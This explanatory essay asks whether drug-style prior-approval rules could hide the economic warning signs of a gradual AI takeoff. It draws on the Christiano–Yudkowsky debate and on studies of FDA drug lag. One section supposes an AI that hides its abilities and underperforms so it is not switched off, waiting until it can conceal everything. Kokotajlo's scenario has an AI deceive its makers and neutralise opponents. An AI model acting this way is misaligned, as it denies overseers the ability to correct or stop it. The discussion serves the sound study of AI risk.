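# Do approval delays for beneficial AI hide the warning signs of a gradual takeoff?

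## Gradual takeoff, its expected warning signs, and prior approval

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) uses roughly this definition and takes three classes of takeoff from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

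In a gradual takeoff, AI's effects on the world grow over years, with large effects coming before overwhelming ones. Many writers also call this a "slow takeoff", which can mislead because a takeoff of a few years belongs to Bostrom's moderate class and would be extremely quick compared with the Industrial Revolution.

The usual reason for expecting any takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the creation of better AI. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, by the essayist Scott Alexander, illustrates this with Codex, an AI programming tool. If Codex does 1% of the work of creating the next AI system, that system arrives slightly sooner. A later tool might do 5% or 50%, and an AI able to do anything humans do could do all of it. If the early and middle stages of this loop last for years, AI has time to change the rest of the economy.

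Whether they will last that long is an old dispute. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Alexander traces it to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk. Hanson expected a change like the Industrial Revolution, in which one invention led to another over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to take between a few hours and a few years to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later became the best-known defender of the gradual view, and stated it in a form that could in principle be tested against economic statistics.

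### Christiano's test

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a gradual takeoff was more likely than a sudden one. Christiano counted a takeoff as gradual if world output, the total value of goods and services produced, doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Christiano also expected a full eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling.

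If output grows at a steady annual rate g and doubles in T years, then (1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Time in which output doubles | Steady growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Alexander puts the current doubling time of world output at roughly 25 years. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's growth forecast for 2026 as 3.1%, which implies a doubling in about 23 years. Christiano's test therefore requires growth to average about six times the present rate for four years before annual growth reaches 100%.

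Without the condition that the four-year span must finish first, every takeoff would count as gradual, because any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year span in which output at least doubles (unless output shrinks in the other three years).

The test does not guarantee four years of clear warning, because it does not specify how growth is spread across those years. Output would also double if it grew by 3%, 8%, 20% and 50% in successive years, but the first year would look ordinary and the second only very good. Someone watching the statistics would have about two years of unmistakable warning, and the first one-year doubling could start immediately afterwards.

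The growth rate of AI's own output also matters. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* separates the part of the economy driven by AI from the rest. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely changes the total, so technical progress can be steady for years before it shows up in the national accounts. A reply to the post, evidently from Christiano, calculates the boundary between gradual and fast takeoff if AI simply substitutes for human work. If the rest of the economy produces 100 units a year and AI output triples annually, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced about 1 unit and the total was about 101. Output therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in the rest of the economy makes up the difference, so this takeoff just qualifies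 as gradual.

If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the economy fails the test. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 12.5 units to 125. In the four years before it, AI adds only about an eighth to total output, which a strong ordinary boom could also do.

The reply expects a slower takeoff than this simple sum implies, because people and AI systems may produce more together than separately. That would bring AI's contribution forward and spread it over more years. Another commenter in the same discussion thinks the effect is small enough to ignore, but would consider a gradual takeoff likely if persuaded otherwise. The reply, written by the leading gradualist, still raises the chance of failing the test from an earlier 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability on paths close to the boundary.

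History has few cases of a fast doubling in world output without a slower one first. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for periods when it doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier within four times that number. The group found two, neither of which was the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably made a similar jump between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Records for such early dates are sparse, and the jumps could shrink with better data.

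### Why gradualists expected a warning

A warning sign is an observation that would be likely if a takeoff were under way and unlikely otherwise. World economic growth of 19% a year would be a strong one, because growth in modern times has never come close to that rate. It would belong to AI's visible economic footprint, meaning the effects of AI that show up in output, productivity, prices, jobs or sales.

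Gradualists expected AI to have a large effect on the world before it posed any great danger. Christiano gives two premises for this in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. Someone should therefore build the worse version first, and it should already be changing the world when the better one arrives. Christiano thinks this reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

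The second premise is more open to objection than the first. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. If AI just short of powerful AI is similarly limited, it will make little money and have little effect. Christiano considers this the best opposing argument, but a weak one, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will work hard to make their AI systems useful at every stage.

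If the premises hold, people could use the years of rapid growth to prepare. In Alexander's account, researchers could study systems slightly below human ability and see how they respond. Governments would have reason to act because something enormous would obviously be happening, and nobody would need to get every detail right in advance. In a fast takeoff, transformative AI might arrive while conventional wisdom still put it thirty years away, and any safety method would have to work without earlier trial and error. People who expect a gradual takeoff can therefore put less effort into finished technical solutions and more into the capacity to steer governments and companies later, but this plan is reasonable only if the warning comes.

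A gradual takeoff allows more time, but that does not make it safe. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a gradual takeoff is more likely to end well overall than a fast one, but not unambiguously safer. One difficulty Alexander mentions is that many governments and firms would be competing throughout, and no single party could control the result. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is more favourable to a gradual takeoff (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities).

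The economic warning also requires that people be free to use the weaker systems, which neither premise states. An AI that could drive taxis or read medical scans adds nothing to output in those trades while the law bars it from them. Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano starts from this point, and its strength depends on the kind of law involved.

### Three kinds of rule

Prior approval is a rule that nobody may offer a product or service until an authority has permitted it. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes regulating advanced AI this way. It describes the typical scheme as one in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments showing that it is safe. The standard example is new medicines in the United States, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve.

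The origin of that system shows what prior approval changes. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and had killed more than 100 people by the time FDA staff recovered the remaining stock. Under the rules at the time, the product reached the public first, and the authorities learned of the danger from the deaths. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

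A firm with a duty to report or register can act without waiting for approval, as long as it informs the authorities. When Salvador wrote in 2024, the only comprehensive federal measures on the most capable AI models in the United States were reporting duties. A 2023 presidential order required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but not to wait for a permit. No existing model had yet exceeded that threshold. Reporting takes little time and may itself provide a warning, because officials learn about systems before they earn any money.

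Liability after harm does not require a company to get permission or give notice. Under negligence law, a company that fails to take reasonable care may have to compensate the people it injures. Salvador notes that AI developers already face some liability of this kind and treats it as an extra cost of taking risks. Liability can slow a cautious company considerably, but the company still decides for itself when the risk is worth taking.

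Many products fall under more than one of these rules. A company with an approved medical device, for example, may still have to report failures and face lawsuits. Knowing that a product is regulated is therefore not enough to estimate delay, because only prior approval creates a period in which a finished product exists but is illegal to sell.

### The parts of a delay

A working product usually faces several delays, with different causes, before it is in routine use. Required testing is the work a company must do to produce the evidence an authority demands. Official review is the time the authority then takes to examine that evidence and decide. Adoption lag is delay from causes other than approval, such as payment rules, fear of liability, retraining staff and reorganising work.

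American drug law shows why testing and review should be measured separately. The 1938 act gave the FDA 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Amendments in 1962 extended the limit to 180 days and, as Salvador recounts, also required clinical trials of both safety and effectiveness. The longer limit added at most 120 days to that part of the official review. The company must complete the trials before the review begins, and they can take far longer. Measuring the effect of the 1962 change by the agency's deadline alone would therefore miss most of it.

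Approval delay is the time that prior approval adds between a working product and its lawful use, including time spent on required tests. It excludes the time careful companies would spend on testing even without a legal requirement, since doctors, insurers and customers also want evidence. A hypothetical medical device might spend three years in trials and one year in review, then take four more years to reach most hospitals. If its maker would have run one year of trials anyway, the approval delay is two years of extra testing plus one year of review, or three years in all. Counting only the review would give one year, and counting the whole interval would give eight.

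Even in this simple case, the delay is hard to measure for two reasons. The waits can overlap, because hospitals may train staff and negotiate payment while the review continues. Abolishing a one-year review would then bring routine use forward by less than a year. The starting point is also uncertain. A company may wrongly believe it has a working product, as Massengill did in 1937, and testing is partly how it finds out. Some of the time in trials is therefore development, and an estimate that counts all of it as regulatory delay will be too high.

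### The question in two parts

The claim that approval delays hide a gradual takeoff combines two questions, and the answers could differ.

Approval delays could make quiet economic statistics less reassuring, although economic growth of 19% a year would be just as convincing a sign of takeoff with approval rules as without them. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a takeoff is under way, and a 90% chance that a takeoff would show in the statistics by now. If the statistics are quiet, that person should lower the probability of a takeoff to about 9%. If approval delays reduce the chance that a takeoff would show to 40%, the same quiet statistics justify lowering it only to about 38%. The real size of the effect depends on how much of AI's economic value needs prior approval and how long approval delays it.

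The effect also depends on whether the same law restricts dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause very large harm, such as help with weapons, large-scale hacking or escape from human control. If developers needed permission to build systems with such abilities, or to use them inside their own companies, approval might delay the dangers along with the benefits and keep events in the order gradualists expected. If the law delays only products like medical devices and driverless taxis, the warning signs can come late without any delay to the dangers.

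## The argument that approval delays hide the signs

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky read Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* and wrote objections to it section by section. The two then debated in an online chat. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), makes the argument about approval delays in scattered remarks, including a short passage headed "Deployment lag".

Deployment lag is the time between when a technology first works and when it is widely used. Yudkowsky attributed much of it to regulation and to slow companies and governments, which better AI would not fix. If governments wanted to double output, they could already open their borders and let people build more houses. They allow neither, and Yudkowsky expected them to forbid AIs from building houses too. Flawless machine translation might arrive years before AGI, but it would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place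 because they are not language barriers. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but in Yudkowsky's account it then takes years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that could design one in an hour would hardly get it to patients sooner.

An AI that had escaped human control would not seek FDA approval before acting. Yudkowsky therefore expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until the catastrophe.

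Yudkowsky gave the clearest example later in the chat. He imagined a company whose technology was about to end the world. The same technology could drive a car, but regulators would not approve the car until a few years after the world had ended. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that ordinary people may still be unable to buy a self-driving car when AI destroys the world. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities, though the forecast was about buying a self-driving car rather than riding in one.

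### Five premises

Yudkowsky never set the argument out in steps, but it has five premises:

1. Useful AI comes before dangerous AI.
2. The valuable uses of that AI need permission.
3. Permission takes longer than the gap between useful AI and dangerous AI.
4. Dangerous AI needs no permission.
5. People rely on economic signs to judge whether danger is near.

All five are empirical, though some are much easier to check than others.

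Christiano expects useful AI to come before dangerous AI, and Yudkowsky grants this only for the sake of argument. If a dangerous capability appeared before AI had many profitable uses, this expectation would be wrong, and there would be no economic warning for approval rules to delay.

The claim that valuable uses of AI need permission is a matter of degree, because only some of AI's value depends on approval. Rapid AI-driven growth in large industries that need no permits would refute the strong version, in which approval delays hide nearly all the warning signs.

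The premise that dangerous AI requires no permission holds only if the law leaves developers free to build it and use it internally. A licensing system that reliably stopped them would make the premise false. Although the law can't restrain an AI that has already escaped, it could restrain a company before it trains one.

Governments might act on laboratory tests or accidents while economic growth was still ordinary. If they did, a delay in the economic signs would matter much less.

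The premise about timing depends on the lengths of three periods. Let G be the number of years between a useful system and a dangerous one, L the approval delay, and A the time that adoption takes before the effect shows in the statistics. If adoption starts only after approval, the sign appears L + A years after the useful system is built, compared with A years if there is no approval rule. Approval therefore makes a timely warning late only if A < G < L + A.

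*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* provides a stand-in for the gap. The researcher Tom Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, then significantly superhuman AI within another year. This suggests a gap of roughly four years. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| Gap (G) | Adoption (A) | Approval delay (L) | Sign without approval rule | Sign with approval rule | Result |
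|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 3 years | Year 2 | Year 5 | Approval makes the warning late |
| 4 years | 5 years | 3 years | Year 5 | Year 8 | Late in either case |
| 10 years | 2 years | 3 years | Year 2 | Year 5 | In time in either case |

A long approval delay is therefore not enough to establish the argument. If hospitals and factories take five years to adopt a new system anyway, the warning would still come too late if the permit were abolished. Davidson's estimate is also an imperfect measure of the gap. The gap could start earlier, because AI that can do 5% of jobs comes before AI that can do 20%, and its makers could start seeking approval earlier too. It could also end earlier, because an AI might become dangerous well before it was superhuman at everything.

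### Two other reasons for missing signs

Yudkowsky has other reasons to expect little warning, and they would still apply if every approval rule were repealed. Alexander's summary lists regulation among Yudkowsky's "contingent" disagreements with Christiano, along with the possibility that AIs will hide their abilities. They disagree more basically about whether AI progress is smooth.

Alexander illustrates the hiding problem with an AI that has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months and expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon. It will reach 800 in a year. If it thinks people would switch it off on learning this, it has reason to seem weaker until then, and output during that year will be lower than its abilities would allow. Yudkowsky adds that an AI would wait while it could conceal only 95% of what it is doing, and act once it was certain of concealing everything. Its behaviour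 could therefore change suddenly even if its skill at concealment grew smoothly. Human developers might also hold back an early capability if showing it would bring them unwelcome attention.

Yudkowsky's favourite comparison for AI progress is a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies away if each round of splitting atoms produces 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last, but keeps growing if the figure is 1.001, so two reactors with almost identical designs can behave very differently. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold. Systems just below it would have little effect on the world, so there would be no large economic sign for approval delays to hide.

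Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Catching a model underperforming on purpose would support the worry about concealment, but it would not be evidence about permits. If Christiano is right that AI improves smoothly, that would not affect the approval argument, because the argument assumes that useful systems arrive first. Faster approval could restore only the warning that approval had delayed.

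### AI of intermediate power

Christiano had already addressed long deployment lags in his essay. He argued that present AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so AI of intermediate power should take an intermediate time.

This is plausible for adoption lag. A company has to rearrange its work around a weak tool, while a system that can follow ordinary instructions and do a whole job requires fewer changes. Approval is different, because a trial that must follow patients for two years takes two years no matter how capable the system that designed the drug is.

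Yudkowsky went further and argued that improvements fail in the economy unless they are large enough to get around the rules. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early private digital currency, would have been illegal, but Bitcoin succeeded because it held regulators off for long enough. He thought regulation accounted for most of the cost of aircraft, medical technology and housing, which left little room for a general AI revolution until AI could overthrow governments.

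Christiano answered that AI could help to make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, and everything that goes into a data centre. Some jurisdictions might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that its regulators all make the same mistakes "with an almost perfect precision".

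Open borders are weak evidence for this. Voters in most rich countries have similar reasons to resist mass immigration, but a country that allowed AI-run factories when its neighbours did not would gain exports and tax revenue. One such country could provide the warning. If a country with 2% of world output grew by 20% a year instead of 3%, world growth would rise by only about a third of a percentage point, which is easy to miss, but the change in the country's own statistics would be impossible to explain away. Christiano's reply therefore works only if people watch individual countries and industries as well as the world total.

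Carl Shulman, a researcher on the economics of advanced AI, argued sector by sector in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* that the main obstacle was immature technology rather than permits. Current law permits robotic factories, which are limited mainly by the range of tasks that robots can do cheaply enough, and manufacturers can put new plants in friendly jurisdictions. Software is already allowed to run farm machinery and food processing. Warehouses face few rules, and their logistics are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, while restaurants, grocery stores and hotels together are worth around a trillion. Even in driving, Shulman saw much enthusiasm among regulators for cars with humanlike accident rates, and thought that Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, had not yet reached that standard.

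Christiano also doubted the example of the car approved after the end of the world. He thought self-driving cars would probably be in wide use by then, so the question was whether companies could send the latest improvements to cars already on the road. That depends on whether a permit covers later updates. If it does, the public waits once and then gets each improvement quickly. Otherwise, each significant change needs a new permit and another wait. Yudkowsky conceded that ten years would be enough for many countries to approve self-driving cars, so the argument is strongest for short gaps.

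Near the end of the chat, Christiano summarized Yudkowsky's view as being that somebody might come out of nowhere with a model that could end the world, but not with one that earned a lot of money. The obstacles he listed were regulatory bottlenecks, local opposition to building, and a general unwillingness to do things. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, adding that the world-ending system might also be the first of its kind to work. Much of what Christiano listed is adoption lag, so the position Yudkowsky accepted covers more than approval delays.

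Christiano conceded in turn that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day became willing. The disagreement is over whether such restraint will exist in AI research, which a company can do on its own computers without asking a regulator.

Yudkowsky named some exceptions to the rule that regulation blocks AI's profits. When asked which products' income might jump, he pointed to relatively unregulated ones such as Codex and romantic chatbots, and elsewhere he mentioned translation. If the approval argument is right, software and online services should grow fast while medicine and construction change little. Slow growth everywhere would fit the argument poorly, because approval delays can't explain slow growth in unregulated uses.

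Heavy investment in AI before the catastrophe would also count against Yudkowsky's picture of an ordinary economy, even if regulators were still holding up the products. Christiano predicted that trillions of dollars would go into AI research and hardware, largely in the hope of future profit, and that revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" under his model, because investment on that scale would normally require profits that bureaucracy could not block.

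### Claims that regulation closes most of the economy

Two writers who were not discussing catastrophe have argued that regulation will keep AI's effects from showing up in the productivity figures. Eli Dourado's *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023) looks at four large industries. In housing, the main obstacle is land-use policy. Energy companies face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits before they can build a solar farm or a transmission line. Rules such as a fifty-year ban on supersonic flight over land hold back American transport. In health, Dourado cites an estimate that the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. The one industry Dourado is sure AI will disrupt is media, which needs no permits but makes up perhaps 2% of world output. If AI doubled the value of everything the media produce over five years, it would add about 0.4 percentage points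 a year to world growth, too little to distinguish from an ordinary period of good growth.

If Dourado is right, statistics that show little change are weak evidence about what AI can do, which helps Yudkowsky's case. But the examples involve several kinds of obstacle. A solar farm needs a permit whether or not AI designed it, and the estate agents' commission of nearly 6%, which Dourado expected the internet to eliminate, survives for other reasons. Dourado attributes even the rise in trial costs mostly to dysfunction in the industry.

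Dourado's historical comparison is also evidence against blaming approval delays. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Dourado notes that American productivity growth has been dismal since 2005 despite smartphones and the internet. Few of those products needed approval before they were sold, so a technology can evidently spread through daily life with little effect on measured productivity even without approval delays.

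A commenter in the forum discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* pointed out that the list of industries leaves out semiconductors. If machines increasingly do mental work, growth may depend on how fast companies build computing capacity, and the semiconductor industry has plenty of room to expand even if housing and health don't grow.

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, makes the stronger claim in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* that AI is "already illegal for most of the economy". His evidence is a chart of inflation-adjusted prices in a dozen sectors. Prices have fallen for goods such as televisions, where technology is free to improve production, and have risen in education, health care and housing, where he says regulators and protected industries shut technology out. Because those three sectors keep getting more expensive, they take up a growing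 share of the economy, and he expects that share to approach 99%.

The chart does not show that technology is illegal in the expensive sectors, because prices also rise where work is hard to automate. Schools and hospitals must compete for staff with industries in which each worker produces more every year. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, and it can occur without regulation. Most of the barriers on Andreessen's list, which include monopolies, price fixing and professional licences, do not make technology illegal. For example, a licensed doctor may be free to use an AI tool that could not lawfully practise alone. Andreessen also has a financial interest in lighter regulation, and he was arguing that AI would not cause unemployment, a claim that is easier to defend if hardly anyone can use AI.

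### Competition between states

Governments may drop their restrictions once the possible gains become large enough. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) cite Yudkowsky among those who think regulation could prevent very fast growth, which they define as more than 30% a year. They answer that AI that can widely replace human labour could raise output by several orders of magnitude and bring overwhelming military advantages. A government that held back would risk falling behind its rivals. Better software and cheaper chips would also make advanced AI easier to build in secret, so enforcing a ban would take more and more surveillance.

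Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy, and arms control has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. They also cite England, which tried to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government gave up. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth.

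This is a good answer to anyone who expects regulation to suppress growth for decades, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, whose argument requires a delay of only a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, and England's bans lasted about sixty years before repeal. Those bans also restricted exports, so they show how hard it is to stop a technology from crossing borders, but not how quickly a government approves a new product at home.

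The nuclear comparison even gives the approval argument some support. States developed nuclear weapons in secret and under intense competition, while they regulated nuclear power heavily. A state racing its rivals in AI might likewise start with weapons, hacking and spying, which add little to measured economic output, and leave its rules for medical devices unchanged. Competition would then make the dangerous uses arrive sooner without making the economic warning signs much more visible.

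Governments also won't fear losing out on 20% growth until they have good reason to think that AI can produce it, and approval rules may delay a demonstration. One permissive country could provide it, so the competition argument depends on Christiano's point about differences between jurisdictions.

### Economic growth as a late measure

A more general objection is that economic growth was never a good measure of takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that people trying to reduce the risks of AI should care about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to do so. The AI capabilities that speed up the economy may differ from those that lead to a point of no return, and the delays before they have these effects may differ too. Anyone who expects both events at about the same time has to explain why.

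Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, describes several ways the point of no return could come before economic growth accelerates. Transforming the economy requires designing and testing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Political influence can work faster and might need fewer machines. A single very capable AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but could be worth the price as an adviser to a political faction. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so that growth did not accelerate even though the technology existed.

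Kokotajlo describes one scenario very close to Yudkowsky's. In it, new inventions take several years to spread widely enough to affect world output, but an AI that deceives its makers needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. By the time there are enough robots and self-driving cars to matter, far more advanced AI exists, and annual growth jumps from 3% to 300%. Kokotajlo doesn't specify whether the lag comes from approval, factory building or both, so the scenario makes late economic signs plausible but doesn't show that approval delays cause them.

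Kokotajlo also draws an analogy to European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. For many of the people they conquered, the point of no return came long before world output accelerated. Kokotajlo warns against leaning heavily on this analogy, and one reason for caution is that anyone watching ships and forts would have had plenty of warning.

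One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so growth should speed up somewhat before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, which could easily include the tasks needed for at least one catastrophe. The 30% is a guess, and Kokotajlo considers the whole case inconclusive. The point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up.

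Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better measure than world output. Approval delays affect it much less, because investors pay for profits they expect later. If they discount future income at 10% a year, a three-year delay eliminates a product's sales during those years but reduces the present value of its profits by only about 25%. A temporary delay should therefore not keep share prices flat, though they can mislead in other ways, since investors may be too excited or may fail to see what is coming.

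### Alarm without action

Christiano expected very powerful AI to emerge in a world where crazy things were already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out". In Kokotajlo's slow-deployment scenario, profitable early products and obvious research progress also alarm people well before growth accelerates. Both writers assume that this alarm would be useful.

Yudkowsky answered with the example of Covid-19, which was visible to everyone and came in fairly predictable waves. He complained that governments still let the FDA carry on at a leisurely pace, and that rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. Politicians were reacting in their own way, and the measures Yudkowsky would have taken were not up for discussion. He offered this as a criticism of Christiano's essay in general, not as an argument for a fast takeoff.

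The example is less one-sided than Yudkowsky made it seem. The FDA authorised the first Covid vaccine for emergency use in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was much faster than for earlier vaccines, though still extremely slow compared with a design time of one day. If useful AI came four years before dangerous AI, an eleven-month approval delay would leave most of that time for a warning. But regulators moved that fast in an emergency that was already killing people, and they might not see the same urgency in a better diagnostic tool or a driverless taxi.

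Covid is also a problem for the approval argument. If governments would fail to act even on an unmistakable sign, seeing that sign sooner through faster permits would not add much safety. In the chat, Christiano said that he cared a lot about the last six months before a catastrophe and expected things to be clearer by then. Yudkowsky had less faith that others would see "what reality is screaming in their faces".

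Alarm can also slow approval, as it did after the Massengill deaths. Erdil and Besiroglu think large, visible AI failures could frighten people into restricting AI. If the new rules covered only products on sale, they would delay the economic signs further.

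## Drug lag: comparisons across time and countries

The approval argument depends on how long approval takes and how many products it stops. Medicines are an imperfect model for AI, but few approval systems have as long a record as drug approval. Most of the research concerns the Kefauver-Harris amendments to American drug law, which Congress passed unanimously in 1962. Like the 1938 law, they followed a public alarm. Congress had held angry hearings on drug prices and advertising in the late 1950s. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, the clinical pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna think these would almost certainly have led to nothing without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies, nearly all of them in Europe. The FDA had never approved thalidomide, and Wardell and Lasagna argue that the new requirements would not have prevented a similar disaster.

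### What the 1962 amendments changed

Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, which required many more tests. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, describe three other changes. Companies had to send the FDA their animal results and a research plan before giving a drug to people. The FDA gained control over advertising claims. Applications were no longer approved automatically when the FDA missed its deadline. The average time from application to approval rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967 onward, according to figures that Grabowski and colleagues call quite crude.

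Companies also introduced far fewer new drugs in the United States. They introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs whose active compound had never been on the market) from 1957 to 1961, 93 in the next five years, and 76 in the five years after that.

People use "drug lag" for three effects of approval rules. The rules can delay a drug, make it too expensive to develop, or keep out one that is useless or harmful. Any warning sign a product would have given comes late if the product is delayed and never comes if the product is abandoned, while a useless product would have added little real value anyway. Annual counts of new drugs do not measure waiting time or distinguish good drugs that companies abandoned from bad ones that the FDA rejected.

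### Peltzman's missing drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the loss in 1973. According to the summary in *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), he estimated that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. The 41 is his forecast for the years after 1962 had the amendments not passed. Peltzman assumed that companies develop drugs in response to demand, after a delay, and measured demand by such things as prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He fitted this relationship to data for 1948 to 1962, used it to predict later introductions, and attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

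Peltzman found little evidence that the FDA had mainly been turning away useless drugs. If it had, the drugs that reached the market after 1962 should have been noticeably better. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective were more common before 1963, but they made up a slightly larger share of sales afterwards. The later drugs also held their sales no better than earlier ones once doctors had experience with them. Peltzman concluded that the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) gives the main dollar estimates as costs of $350–450 million and benefits of $100 million.

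The weak point is the forecast, which leaves out changes in the supply of discoveries. Chemists may have been running out of easy ones. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies wary of new drugs, and better toxicology may have made testing more expensive. Any of these would have reduced introductions without a new law, but Peltzman's method would still have led him to attribute the drop to the law. Gieringer, himself a critic of the FDA, notes that the slowdown began some months before the amendments took effect and that other countries had a similar one. He also doubts that sales measure health benefits, since worthless patent medicines used to sell very well.

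In his one comparison with another country, Peltzman found that American drug introductions fell by 54% relative to British ones. If the United States had kept pace with Britain, it would have had roughly 35 new drugs a year (16 divided by 0.46), making the loss about 19 drugs a year instead of 25. That estimate may be too low, because many of Britain's new drugs came from American laboratories, and a rule that delayed them in the United States could also reduce the British count.

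Gieringer cites a later estimate by Steven Wiggins, who used only data from the 1970s and found that regulation reduced drug introductions by 60%. This is almost the same as Peltzman's figure, but it does not rely on projections from the 1950s.

### Britain as a control

Another economist, Martin Baily, tried in 1972 to separate regulation from the exhaustion of easy discoveries using American data alone. Grabowski and colleagues set out the model:

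log(N/E) = a − bD − cP

N is the number of new drugs that American companies discovered and introduced in a year, and E is their research spending about five years earlier. D is 0 up to 1961 and 1 from 1962, so b measures the effect of the amendments. P is an average of past introductions, used as a proxy for how much of the field chemists had already explored. Baily found that both the amendments and past exploration had an effect. The estimate of b was 1.34, which means the amendments multiplied the research cost of a new drug by about 3.8.

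When Grabowski and colleagues added data up to 1974, the exhaustion effect nearly disappeared (c fell from 0.039 to 0.003) and b rose to 2.26, which implies that costs increased more than ninefold. These estimates are not reliable, since five more years of data changed them this much.

They turned to Britain for a better comparison. Dwindling research opportunities, fear after thalidomide and advances in toxicology should have affected both countries, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. This table gives the number of new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced per million inflation-adjusted dollars of research.

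| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two. Grabowski and colleagues then ran regressions on the assumption that factors other than regulation reduced American productivity at the British rate. They estimated that regulation raised the cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total rise in costs over the decade.

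The British figures after 1970 give this some support. Once Britain began to require proof of effectiveness, its productivity fell by 58% from one period to the next, while American productivity fell by 26%.

Britain is an imperfect control. It set up a committee in 1963 to review the safety of drugs before sale, and British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so American rules raised their costs too. Both problems make the estimate too low, as Grabowski and colleagues intended. The estimate could instead be too high if fear of lawsuits grew more in the United States than in Britain, because the method would attribute the effect of that fear to the FDA. The British data also include only two years before 1962.

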